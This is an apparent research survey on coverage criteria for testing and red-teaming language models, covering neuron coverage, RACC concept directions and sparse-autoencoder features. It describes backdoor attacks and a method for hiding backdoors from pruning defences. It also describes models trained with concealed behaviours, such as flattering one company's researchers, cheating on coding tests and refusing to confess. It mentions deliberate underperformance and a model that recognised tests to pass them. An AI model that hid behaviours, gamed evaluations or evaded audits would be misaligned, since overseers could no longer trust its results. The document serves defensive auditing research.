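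Xie and colleagues compared LeCov with a control that replaced the coverage check with a random decision. On one collection of factual questions, Llama-2 answered incorrectly on 60% of the randomly guided tests and 86% of those guided by the looser coverage rule. This is some of the best evidence for coverage guidance in language models. But the tool could delete, insert or swap words, which can change a question's meaning. If coverage guidance selects more garbled questions, some of the additional wrong answers may not be real failures.

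### Why coverage saturates so quickly

The number of tokens makes full neuron coverage easy to reach. Suppose a neuron passes the threshold on one token in a thousand. If a tester measures one token per prompt and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one of 1,500 prompts activates the neuron is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If each prompt has 20 tokens and all of them count, there are 30,000 chances and activation is practically certain.

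LeCov's looser rule has this saturation problem. Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 tests from questions in a single category, and these already covered 83% to 91% of neurons in three models. Tests from all categories covered 97% to almost 100%. Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily prevent saturation either. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, BERT's NC was 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so adversarial texts couldn't raise it noticeably. At 0.75, it was 83.0%, which left some room for an increase.

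Scores also depend on how researchers count, so a higher threshold does not always solve the problem. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured NC on Llama-2-7B-Chat at a threshold of 0.25 and found that a small set of harmful prompts covered 99% of neurons. Zhou and colleagues used the same model and threshold, but their 1,500 ordinary queries covered only 51% of neurons in the attention layers and 77% in the MLP layers. The two studies probably differ in which activations they count, so a threshold that works in one may be useless in the other.

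TKNP has the opposite problem, since its score can keep rising with almost every new prompt. On Qwen, another model in Wei and colleagues' study, the original suite produced 200 patterns. The score rose by exactly 25% whether the researchers added more harmful prompts, paraphrases, harmless prompts or successful attacks.

### Danger or unfamiliar text?

Zhou and colleagues' results could mean that neuron criteria respond to danger, because attack prompts raised coverage more than paraphrases did. But attack prompts also looked very different from the ordinary queries already in the suite. Wei and colleagues ran something close to the reverse experiment. They started with harmful prompts and added either harmless ones or prompts that had successfully produced harmful answers. This table shows the average increase across five neuron criteria and three models:

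| Prompts added | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 8.75% | 7.90% |
| Successful attacks | 9.60% | 12.89% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.56% | 43.26% |

The harmful prompts came from two collections, SorryBench and ORBench. On both, harmless prompts raised coverage by more than twice as much as successful attacks did. Unfamiliar prompts raised coverage the most both here, where they were harmless, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where they were attacks.

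The averages combine very different results for individual criteria. NC hardly changed because it was already saturated, so most of the increase came from TKNC, TKNP and TensorFuzz's clusters. Coverage under Wei and colleagues' own criteria, which measure concepts related to safety, rose much less for harmless prompts.

Other results also suggest that these criteria mainly detect unfamiliar text. In the attention layers, attack prompts raised NC most on Pythia, by 24.07%, although Pythia has no safety training for an attack to defeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions explain part of the increase on such models. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, harmless typos raised SNAC by 20.6 percentage points. If they set the activation ranges from about 5,000 inputs, adding 5,000 new ordinary texts should have raised it by only about 17 points.

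In Wei and colleagues' study, successful attacks raised coverage slightly more than other harmful prompts did, so coverage may also be a weak signal of danger. A better test would compare successful and failed attack prompts written in the same style. If both groups raised coverage equally, a tester could still use neuron criteria to notice that a suite lacks a certain kind of text, but not to tell which of its prompts are dangerous.

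## What to count instead of neurons: concept directions and learned features

Coverage helps testers only if the items it counts are worth testing. A line of code usually is, because the program's behaviour depends on it. Researchers disagree about how networks store what they have learned, so it is unclear whether the same is true of a neuron. Some now count directions in a layer's activation space instead, or items in a dictionary that a second network learns from the network being tested.

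### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the view that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons.

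A layer of four neurons could store six concepts this way, one for each pair of neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a network uses four neurons to represent six concepts (cat, car, snow, boat, rain and tree). If a picture of a cat and a picture of a car together activate all four neurons, neuron coverage is 100%, even though no test has included the other four concepts. If each concept had its own neuron, the same two pictures would cover 2/6 of the neurons.

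Each row of the table is a concept direction, a direction in the layer's activation space that tracks something a person would recognise. When directions are packed this tightly, different combinations of concepts can produce the same activations. A picture with both a cat and a car produces (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a picture of a tree in the snow, so later layers can't distinguish the two pictures. Larger layers have room for patterns that overlap less, but superposition still works only if few concepts are present at once.

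### The case for counting neurons after all

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped publish some of the early evidence for superposition, and now thinks he and others misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he re-examines a well-known case where an image network seemed to store a car concept among unrelated dog neurons. He found that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also retrained the same kind of network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version.

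Neurons in many recent language models can have both strongly positive and strongly negative activations, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

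Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Coverage also depends on which activations count, so at a low threshold a text about steam engines would cover the Titanic neuron. Even a test that activates a neuron strongly may not exercise everything the neuron does, because neurons can start responding to related features during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Once a test containing "diy" has covered this neuron, a test containing the full phrase adds nothing to the score.

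Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

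That is good evidence against the most chaotic version of superposition, but it doesn't make neuron coverage a good measure of testing. A neuron can contribute a single concept each time and still take part in very different behaviour on different prompts. Once a prompt about password cracking had covered the John neuron, a question about the Bible would add no coverage for that neuron, even if the model answered it wrongly. The John neuron also acts through negative activations, which neuron coverage ignores. Facts are usually spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap generally had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, and covering each of those neurons on a separate prompt wouldn't test the fact.

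In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model in which each token passes through only a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. These results suggest that a better neuron criterion might give each neuron two targets, one at each extreme, with limits set from that neuron's own percentiles. NBC has the same structure, but its limits are the highest and lowest training activations, and few ordinary inputs go beyond them.

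Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, they could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such descriptions would make it much easier to write a test for an uncovered neuron.

The list of neurons would still be very long. In a forum reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), asks whether the Goodfire findings also hold for gibberish and for prompts meant to break a model's safety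 training. The answer matters more for red-teaming than the average over ordinary text does.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, a coverage criterion can reasonably count MLP neurons, but in the residual stream it has to find meaningful directions first instead of counting the separate numbers.

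### How RACC finds its directions

In RACC, Wei and colleagues count directions that distinguish harmful prompts from one another. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts for calibration, balanced across the kinds of harm to be tested.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden state h(x), the list of numbers that a block passes on, at four middle layers. For each layer, calculate the average μ.
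3. Apply principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the prompts differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Keep the first 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄.
4. For each test prompt x, calculate how far it lies along each direction: f_j(x) = v_jᵀ(h(x) − μ).
5. Score the test suite with six criteria at each layer and average the results over the layers.

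For some of the criteria, the researchers also sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their 64 values. Most of the criteria resemble older ones:

| Criterion | What it counts | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage (SFC) | Directions on which a test exceeds 5 | NC |
| Top-k feature coverage (TKFC) | Directions that are among a test's two strongest | TKNC |
| Feature intensity coverage (FIC) | Sections reached, with ten per direction | KMNC |
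| Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) | Clusters that a test falls into | TensorFuzz's clusters |
| Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) | Pairs of directions on which one test exceeds 2.5 | DeepCT's neuron pairs |
| Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) | Clusters with a test more than 8 from the centre | Surprise coverage |

Each score is a share of the possible total. For a test suite T, three of the formulas are

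SFC(T) = |{j : f_j(x) > 5 for at least one x ∈ T}| / 64

PCC(T) = |{(i, j) : f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 for at least one x ∈ T}| / 2,016

CBC(T) = |{m : for at least one x ∈ T, c_m is the nearest centre and ‖f(x) − c_m‖ > 8}| / 32

where 2,016 is the number of pairs among 64 directions, f(x) is the list of a prompt's 64 values, and c_m is the centre of cluster m.

Suppose there were only three directions, for weapons, fraud and harassment. A prompt about weapons has the values (6, 1, 0) and one about fraud has (0, 7, 1). Together they give an SFC of 2/3 and a PCC of 0. Adding a prompt about selling fake weapons, with the values (4, 4, 0), leaves SFC unchanged but raises PCC to 1/3. PCC can therefore detect a combination of concepts that neuron coverage would miss.

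Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, since v_j and −v_j describe the same line. SFC and PCC count only positive values, so an arbitrary choice of sign determines which end the tests have to reach.

### Harmless prompts and successful attacks

RACC was much better than the neuron criteria at ignoring harmless prompts. These are the average increases across the six criteria and three models when Wei and colleagues added different prompts to a harmful suite:

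| Prompts added | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 2.68% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 6.74% |
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 11.02% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 17.89% |

The same harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average by more than 20% and 40%. When the harmless prompts replaced some of the harmful ones instead, RACC's average fell by 4.90% and 9.57%, while the neuron-level average rose by 16.76% and 30.35%. Neuron-level coverage seems to rise with almost any unfamiliar text, while RACC measures novelty only along its 64 directions.

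The harmless prompts were an easy test, however, because they were everyday instructions that differed from the harmful prompts in topic as well as intent. RACC derives its directions only from harmful prompts, without contrasting them with harmless prompts on the same topic. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the prompt that raised PCC most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers, and it covered 276 pairs of directions. A harder test would add many harmless questions about hacking, weapons and fraud.

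The evidence that RACC favours successful attacks is weaker. Wei and colleagues expected attacks to raise coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts, but on SorryBench, average SFC rose by 5.01% for attacks and 5.18% for ordinary harmful prompts. On Vicuna, one of the three models, the average of all six criteria rose by 7.63% for attacks and 7.62% for ordinary harmful prompts.

Wei and colleagues then varied the main setting of each criterion on Vicuna, testing three values for each of six criteria on two benchmarks. Attacks raised coverage less than ordinary harmful prompts did in 29 of the 36 comparisons and more in four, although the paper describes the opposite pattern. The result probably depends on which prompts happened to be in the suites, because some of these runs used the default settings and still differed from the main experiment. In the main experiment on ORBench, attacks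 raised SCC by 16.99% and ordinary harmful prompts by 12.31%. In the second experiment, with the same number of clusters, attacks raised it by 1.09% and ordinary harmful prompts by 10.26%.

A ranking experiment gives better support for RACC. Wei and colleagues mixed successful attacks with failed attempts in a pool that was 70% failures, then repeatedly chose the batch that raised coverage most. Halfway through, they had found an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks with RACC, depending on which of its criteria they combined, and 89 with the neuron criteria. They also scored each ordering, with higher scores for finding successes earlier. A random order would score about 0.5, the neuron criteria scored 0.56, and RACC scored 0.66 to 0.70. This suggests that the neuron criteria provide only a little information about which attacks work and that RACC provides somewhat more.

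RACC also did well at filtering a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. When it selected half the SorryBench pool, 66 to 75% of its choices were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria, which is worse than choosing at random.

### Directions from known harms

The calibration prompts limit what RACC can reveal. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two of ORBench's ten categories of harm, then scored suites of 100 prompts, each drawn from two categories. Compared with a suite from the calibration categories, average coverage was 10.1% lower for suites that shared only one category with the calibration prompts and 25.1% lower for suites that shared none.

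They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means prompts testing a different kind of harm add less to the score, and those may be the tests a developer most needs. If nobody has thought of a danger, the calibration set won't contain it, and a suite can reach full coverage without testing for it. A prompt that tests for an unknown danger adds to the score only if it happens to produce unusual values along directions drawn from known dangers.

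The directions don't seem very specific to the calibrated harms either, since suites with no matching category kept about three quarters of their coverage. Many may reflect wording or sentence form shared by prompts about different harms.

When the calibration set covers all the categories, RACC is a reasonable measure of variety. Increasing the number of categories in a set of 100 prompts from two to ten raised the RACC average by 52.2% and the neuron-level average by 1.1%. This is useful mainly for unlabelled collections, as with Ren and colleagues' test of class variety.

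Treating a direction as a concept is also an assumption. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The same vector steered the model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. If directions found by RACC behaved like this, passing a threshold once would test only one of a direction's effects, and testing two directions separately would reveal little about their combination. Hewitt trained these vectors to have unusual effects, though, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

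### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for concepts without a list of known harms. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items from a much larger dictionary. Each item is called a feature. An encoder turns the activations x into feature activations z, and a decoder uses z to reconstruct x as x̂:

z = ReLU(xW + b)

x̂ = zD + d

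Here W and D are tables of weights, and b and d are biases. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

For the layer with four neurons and six concepts, an ideal SAE would have six features. The cat feature could add the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtract 1, and replace a negative result with zero. On a cat picture, (1, 1, 0, 0), this gives 1. The snow feature, which uses neurons 1 and 3, gives 0, and so do the other four features. The decoder then turns the active cat feature back into (1, 1, 0, 0). After tests with a cat and a car, two of the six features have been active, so feature coverage is 33%, while neuron coverage is 100%.

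This SAE has the same problem with crowded pictures as the network itself. If a cat and a car appear together, all four neurons and all six features are active, so one picture would complete the coverage list without showing snow, a boat, rain or a tree.

In 2023, Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer language model and later scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

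### Feature activation coverage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, turned SAE features into a coverage score for choosing training data. They start with a large reference collection of texts for a task and use a language model to identify which features are relevant to it. A text activates a feature if the feature exceeds a threshold on at least one token. Feature activation coverage, or FAC, is

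FAC = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in the reference data)

Adding data never lowers FAC, and the order of the data doesn't affect it. However, the printed formula can exceed 100%, because the new data may activate relevant features that the reference data doesn't. Counting only features active in both collections would fix this.

The list of missing features is more useful than the score. To fill each gap, Li and colleagues

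1. ask a language model to write a few texts that match the feature's description
2. measure the feature's activation on each text, and pick one text with a strong activation and one with a weak one
3. show both to the language model as examples and ask for more texts
4. keep the new texts that activate the feature most strongly.

The method produced training data for detecting toxic text, judging answers, steering behaviour and following instructions. FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. For following instructions, 2,000 generated examples worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method called MAGPIE. FAC is therefore unlikely to be useful only because larger datasets tend to cover more features. Features missing from one model's data were also useful for training other models, across the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families.

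None of this shows that FAC finds faults. Data that teaches a model what it needs for a task won't necessarily reveal what the model gets wrong, which is the purpose of a test. A model may correctly handle text containing a feature the tests missed, and it may fail on features they have already activated. To check whether FAC helps find faults, researchers could generate the same number of prompts for covered and missing features and compare how many distinct faults each group reveals.

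The method could still show what a set of tests has left out. A developer could use conversations with real users as the reference data and the safety tests as the new data. If the conversations activate a feature that no safety test does, the developer could use the feature's description to write a new test prompt. The reference data needn't be limited to known harms, as RACC's calibration set is. But Li and colleagues' relevance filter could reintroduce that limit if it removed features that don't look dangerous.

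### Missing, split and unreliable features

A feature can only appear on the list if the SAE has learned it. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a reconstruction from an SAE of the time usually reduced a language model's predictions to the standard of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features while raising the model's prediction error only slightly. A suite that activates every learned feature may therefore leave many concepts untested.

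The size of the dictionary is also a choice, and a larger dictionary can split a concept into several features. Suppose a dictionary has features for cats, cars, snow and trees, and the tests activate the first two, for a score of 50%. If a larger dictionary replaces the snow feature with five features for different kinds of snow, the same tests score 2/8, or 25%. KMNC's score similarly depends on the number of sections.

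Features can also be hard to interpret. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, note that feature descriptions usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. These descriptions cover when the feature is active but not how it affects the model. A test based on such a description could activate the feature without exercising the behaviour the feature contributes to.

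Liu and Deng instead used the model's weights to find which words each feature promotes. They counted a feature as meaningful if its top words were spelled alike, if the model represented them similarly, and if the effect was concentrated on a few words. On average, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so no more than half the features in that layer could pass. Features that fail may still be useful, because some may affect which tokens the next attention layer uses. But the result shows that many features don't correspond to an obvious word, which makes them harder to write tests for.

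Liu and Deng found that switching off a meaningful feature typically changed the score of the word it promoted most by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Switching off a comparable feature that had failed the test typically changed that score by only 0.02 to 0.13. Testers could use checks like this to drop features that have little effect on the output, which neuron coverage cannot do.

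*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that small input changes can also alter which features are active. A harmless rewording could therefore raise feature coverage, just as harmless typos raised SNAC.

Feature coverage also can't count the parts of a model's activations that an SAE leaves out, which is a concern for safety testing because some attacks may depend on those parts. Saiyed and colleagues inserted SAEs into language models so that later layers received only the reconstructed activations, then tried attack prompts ending in strings of text optimised to defeat the original models. On Gemma-2-9B, one kind of attack succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE kept about 11 features active per token, and 21.2% when it kept about 310. The SAE may have stopped attacks by removing parts of the activations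 they depend on, but such attacks are fragile, so any disturbance might have stopped some of them.

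## Can internal activations guide red-teaming to hidden behaviour?

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. Red-teamers usually see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can easily miss behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. A model might, for example, give biased answers only to people who work for one company. If such behaviour depends on internal states that ordinary tests never produce, red-teamers could use a list of those states to guide their search.

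The argument for guiding a search this way has four premises:

1. The neurons, directions or features on the list influence what the model does.
2. Inputs that reach new internal states reveal new failures more often than the same number of inputs chosen for varied text.
3. Realistic inputs can reach those states.
4. A person or a program can recognise the failure when it happens.

The conclusion that a model is safe because the tests have covered nearly everything depends on a fifth premise, that the list is complete enough for a high score to be evidence of safety.

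Writing prompts to target uncovered features can waste most of the effort if even one step between finding a feature and recognising a failure rarely succeeds. Suppose a test suite has left 1,000 features uncovered, and half of them influence the output. If testers can write a realistic prompt for 40% of those 500, they have 200 prompts. If 1% of the prompts cause a failure and the testers recognise half of the failures, they discover one. Whether the list of uncovered features is worth using depends on what 200 varied prompts would have found without it.

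### Backdoors in silent neurons

Testers can check whether a neuron influences behaviour by switching it off. This has worked best on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants during training and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, considered a user who pays another company to train a network. The user tests the finished network on ordinary inputs, but a dishonest company can return one that passes these tests and still has a backdoor. The researchers reproduced three such attacks:

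| Network | Trigger | Effect | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | Identifies the wearer as a person the attacker chose | 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | Hears each digit as the next one | 99% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note on the sign | Mistakes the sign for another type | 85% |

In the last convolutional layer of the face network, the sunglasses activated neurons that were almost inactive on ordinary faces. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons in this layer of each network by average activation on clean inputs, then removed them one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. By then, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on the face network, from 77% to 13% on the speech network, and from 98% to 35% on the traffic sign network.

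A neuron coverage report on the user's own tests would have listed these silent neurons as uncovered, but the list would have been long. The attacks stopped working well only after the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, and the first neurons removed were inactive with or without the trigger. A tester working through the list would spend much of the time on neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

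Another reason to examine silent neurons is that later training may not repair them. Training adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one input activates it. When Liu and colleagues retrained the networks on clean data without removing any neurons, the face backdoor disappeared, but the speech backdoor still worked 44% of the time and the traffic sign backdoor 92%. Removing the quiet neurons before retraining lowered these rates to 2% and 29%.

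The defender can delete neurons without finding the sunglasses or anything else that activates them, but a red-teamer has to find an input that does. That can be hard, because the gradient is zero when a ReLU neuron is stuck at zero, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. The search might also find a meaningless pattern that activates the neuron, without revealing that a pair of sunglasses does too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that uncovered neurons can matter, but it doesn't show that searching for inputs that activate them would have exposed the attack.

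### Backdoors that share neurons with normal behaviour

An attacker who expects this defence can get around it. Liu and colleagues built such an attack in four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the neurons that stay quiet.
3. Train the smaller network on data that includes the trigger, so that it has to store the backdoor in the neurons that remain.
4. Put the removed neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay inactive.

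The restored neurons are decoys for a defender who removes the least active neurons first. In the attacked layer of the face network, ordinary and triggered images activated the same neurons and left about 84% inactive. The defender would therefore destroy the network's normal abilities before removing the backdoor. By the time the attack weakened, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23%.

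Neuron coverage fails here too, because ordinary tests have already activated every neuron that the backdoor uses. The trigger must still change the activations somehow, or the network couldn't respond to it. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could make familiar neurons respond more strongly, or suppress neurons that are normally active. It could also activate two familiar neurons that are never active together otherwise. Different criteria would notice these changes:

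| Effect of the trigger | Activation on ordinary inputs | Activation with the trigger | Criterion that shows a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activates a silent neuron | always 0 | 1 | NC |
| Strengthens a familiar neuron | 0 to 1 | 3 | SNAC |
| Silences a busy neuron | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | NBC |
| Combines two familiar neurons | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Coverage of neuron pairs |

Criteria that use a neuron's normal range would work only if the tester measured that range on clean data. If the data included triggered examples, an activation of 3 would fall within the normal range.

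The tester doesn't know in advance which row applies, so a thorough search has to use all of these criteria, and each adds targets unrelated to a backdoor. Retraining may be easier, because ordinary inputs activate the neurons that hold this second kind of backdoor, so training on clean data changes their weights. Removing neurons with low activation and then retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and speech, and to 37% on traffic signs.

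When a behaviour arises by accident, no attacker is trying to hide it, but there is also no reason for it to have dedicated neurons.

### Familiar features in a rare combination

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have hidden behaviours. One was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. This behaviour appears only when a user who seems to work at Anthropic asks for feedback. A test suite with a question about Anthropic and a separate request for comments on an essay would activate the features for both subjects without testing the behaviour, just as an ordinary face and a red car cover both of the neurons that cause the error on the clown.

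Counting combinations of features would reveal this gap, but there are very many of them. A dictionary of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 16,000 features give about 128 million pairs and 683 billion triples.

Covering these combinations takes far fewer tokens than there are combinations, because one token can activate many features. If 50 features are active on a token, it covers 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If no two tokens covered the same combination, about 104,000 tokens would cover every pair and 35 million would cover every triple. A language model can easily process that many tokens.

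Real text is not like that, because some combinations recur often and others hardly ever appear. If three features are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, a given pair will be active together on one token in 100 million, and all three on one in a trillion. Some combinations may never occur in sensible text.

Testers could shorten the list of feature combinations by counting only features that seem relevant to safety. With 200 features, there are 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples. Wei and colleagues count only 2,016 pairs in RACC. But testers would have to judge which features are relevant, and they might leave out a feature for a company's name because it doesn't look dangerous, even though the name could trigger the hidden behaviour.

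A search also doesn't need to cover every combination if the behaviour appears gradually. A model that flatters Anthropic researchers might be slightly warmer to anyone who mentions working in AI. The search could keep a prompt that got a warmer response and build on it, just as a fuzzer can find the door lock's secret number one byte at a time if each correct byte reaches new code. If the behaviour appears only when the whole combination is present, a partial match doesn't change the output. Activations could still help, but only if the model represents the partial match internally and the coverage criterion counts it.

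### New activations or different text?

Red-teamers can vary their prompts without access to a model's activations. They can change the topic, language, style and supposed author, or use a separate model to choose prompts that differ from earlier ones. Guidance from activations is worth the extra effort only if it works better than these methods. Results so far make this doubtful, since neuron criteria often respond more to how unfamiliar a text is than to how dangerous it is.

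The best argument for using activations rather than text variety alone is that similar texts can produce very different internal states. Two requests for feedback might be identical except for the name of the writer's employer. A measure of text variety would count the second as almost a copy of the first. If the model handles the two employers differently, its activations could show that the second prompt is worth keeping. Activations would be most useful when a small change in the prompt has a large effect.

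The fuzzing experiment by Ren and colleagues comes closest to testing this. With the same number of texts, guidance from three neuron criteria produced 29% more failures than random changes did, but calculating coverage took an extra 265 seconds. Random changes would have needed about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000 to produce as many failures. Random changes would therefore be the better choice if the tool could make and test 2,900 more texts in those 265 seconds, or about 11 per second, which is a modest speed for short texts and small classifiers.

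The experiment also had no version that chose texts for their variety. No study seems to have compared guidance from activations with guidance from text variety at an equal budget. Such an experiment could use three searches that start from the same prompts and rewrite them with the same tool:

- One keeps rewritten prompts at random.
- One keeps prompts that differ most from earlier ones, as judged by a separate language model.
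- One keeps prompts that activate new features, or new pairs of features, in the model under test.

Each search would get the same total computing time, including time spent measuring activations or comparing texts. The same judge would check all the answers. The researchers would count distinct failures instead of failing prompts, because a search could otherwise score well by finding 500 versions of one problem.

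The first search is essential because without it, both kinds of guidance could look useful even if the rewriting tool alone were responsible for the results. The same doubt applies to several of the image experiments. If the activation search found more distinct failures than the variety search, that would be the first direct evidence that a model's internal states give red-teamers information they couldn't get from the text.

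### Realistic inputs and altered activations

A list of uncovered states is of little use if only meaningless inputs can reach them. Searches for coverage in driving networks produced completely white images, and a search through a language model's features could similarly produce meaningless text. Descriptions of neurons and features reduce this problem, because a tester who knows that an uncovered feature responds to legal threats can write a prompt that contains one.

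Researchers can also change the activations directly instead of changing the input. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

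Internal access revealed behaviour here that the test results had hidden and that nobody had planted. But the researchers changed the model's activations, not the prompts, so real conversations may never produce the altered state, and some of the 8% may have come from the alteration itself. However, real users don't usually sound like a safety test, so low awareness of being tested may be the model's normal state in use. If so, the altered model is a better guide to its behaviour than the unaltered one. Comparing the rates on tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests could help settle this.

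The case also suggests a practical use for coverage. Neuron coverage would have counted the awareness direction as covered, since many tests activated it, but the suite had too few tests on which it stayed low. A criterion that requires both high and low values would have revealed that gap. It would need only one well-chosen direction, not a complete dictionary of features.

### Recognising a hidden behaviour

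A red-teamer can trigger a hidden behaviour and fail to notice. If a model favours Anthropic researchers, its praise for one researcher's essay looks normal unless the tester also sees the more critical feedback that someone else received for the same essay. A good test oracle would compare the model's feedback on the same essay when only the author's stated employer changes. But a tester who doesn't already suspect favouritism has no reason to vary the employer.

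Sheshadri and colleagues observed this difficulty. One of their models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the AI agents investigating the model mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The SAE features active in this model were related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

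In both cases the agents had the evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. Activation guidance could therefore reach every relevant state and still miss the behaviour. But it could also help agents form the right hypothesis, since an unexpected feature may suggest what to compare.

### Audits with and without internal access

Researchers study how much internal tools help by playing auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly trying to exploit its reward system. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors with access only to inputs and outputs in another 2025 game couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed.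 Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people can't search again for a behaviour they already know about.

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each, making 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess by having it imitate evasive answers, and they also penalised one model in each pair for confessing.

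The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write about 25,000 tokens and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

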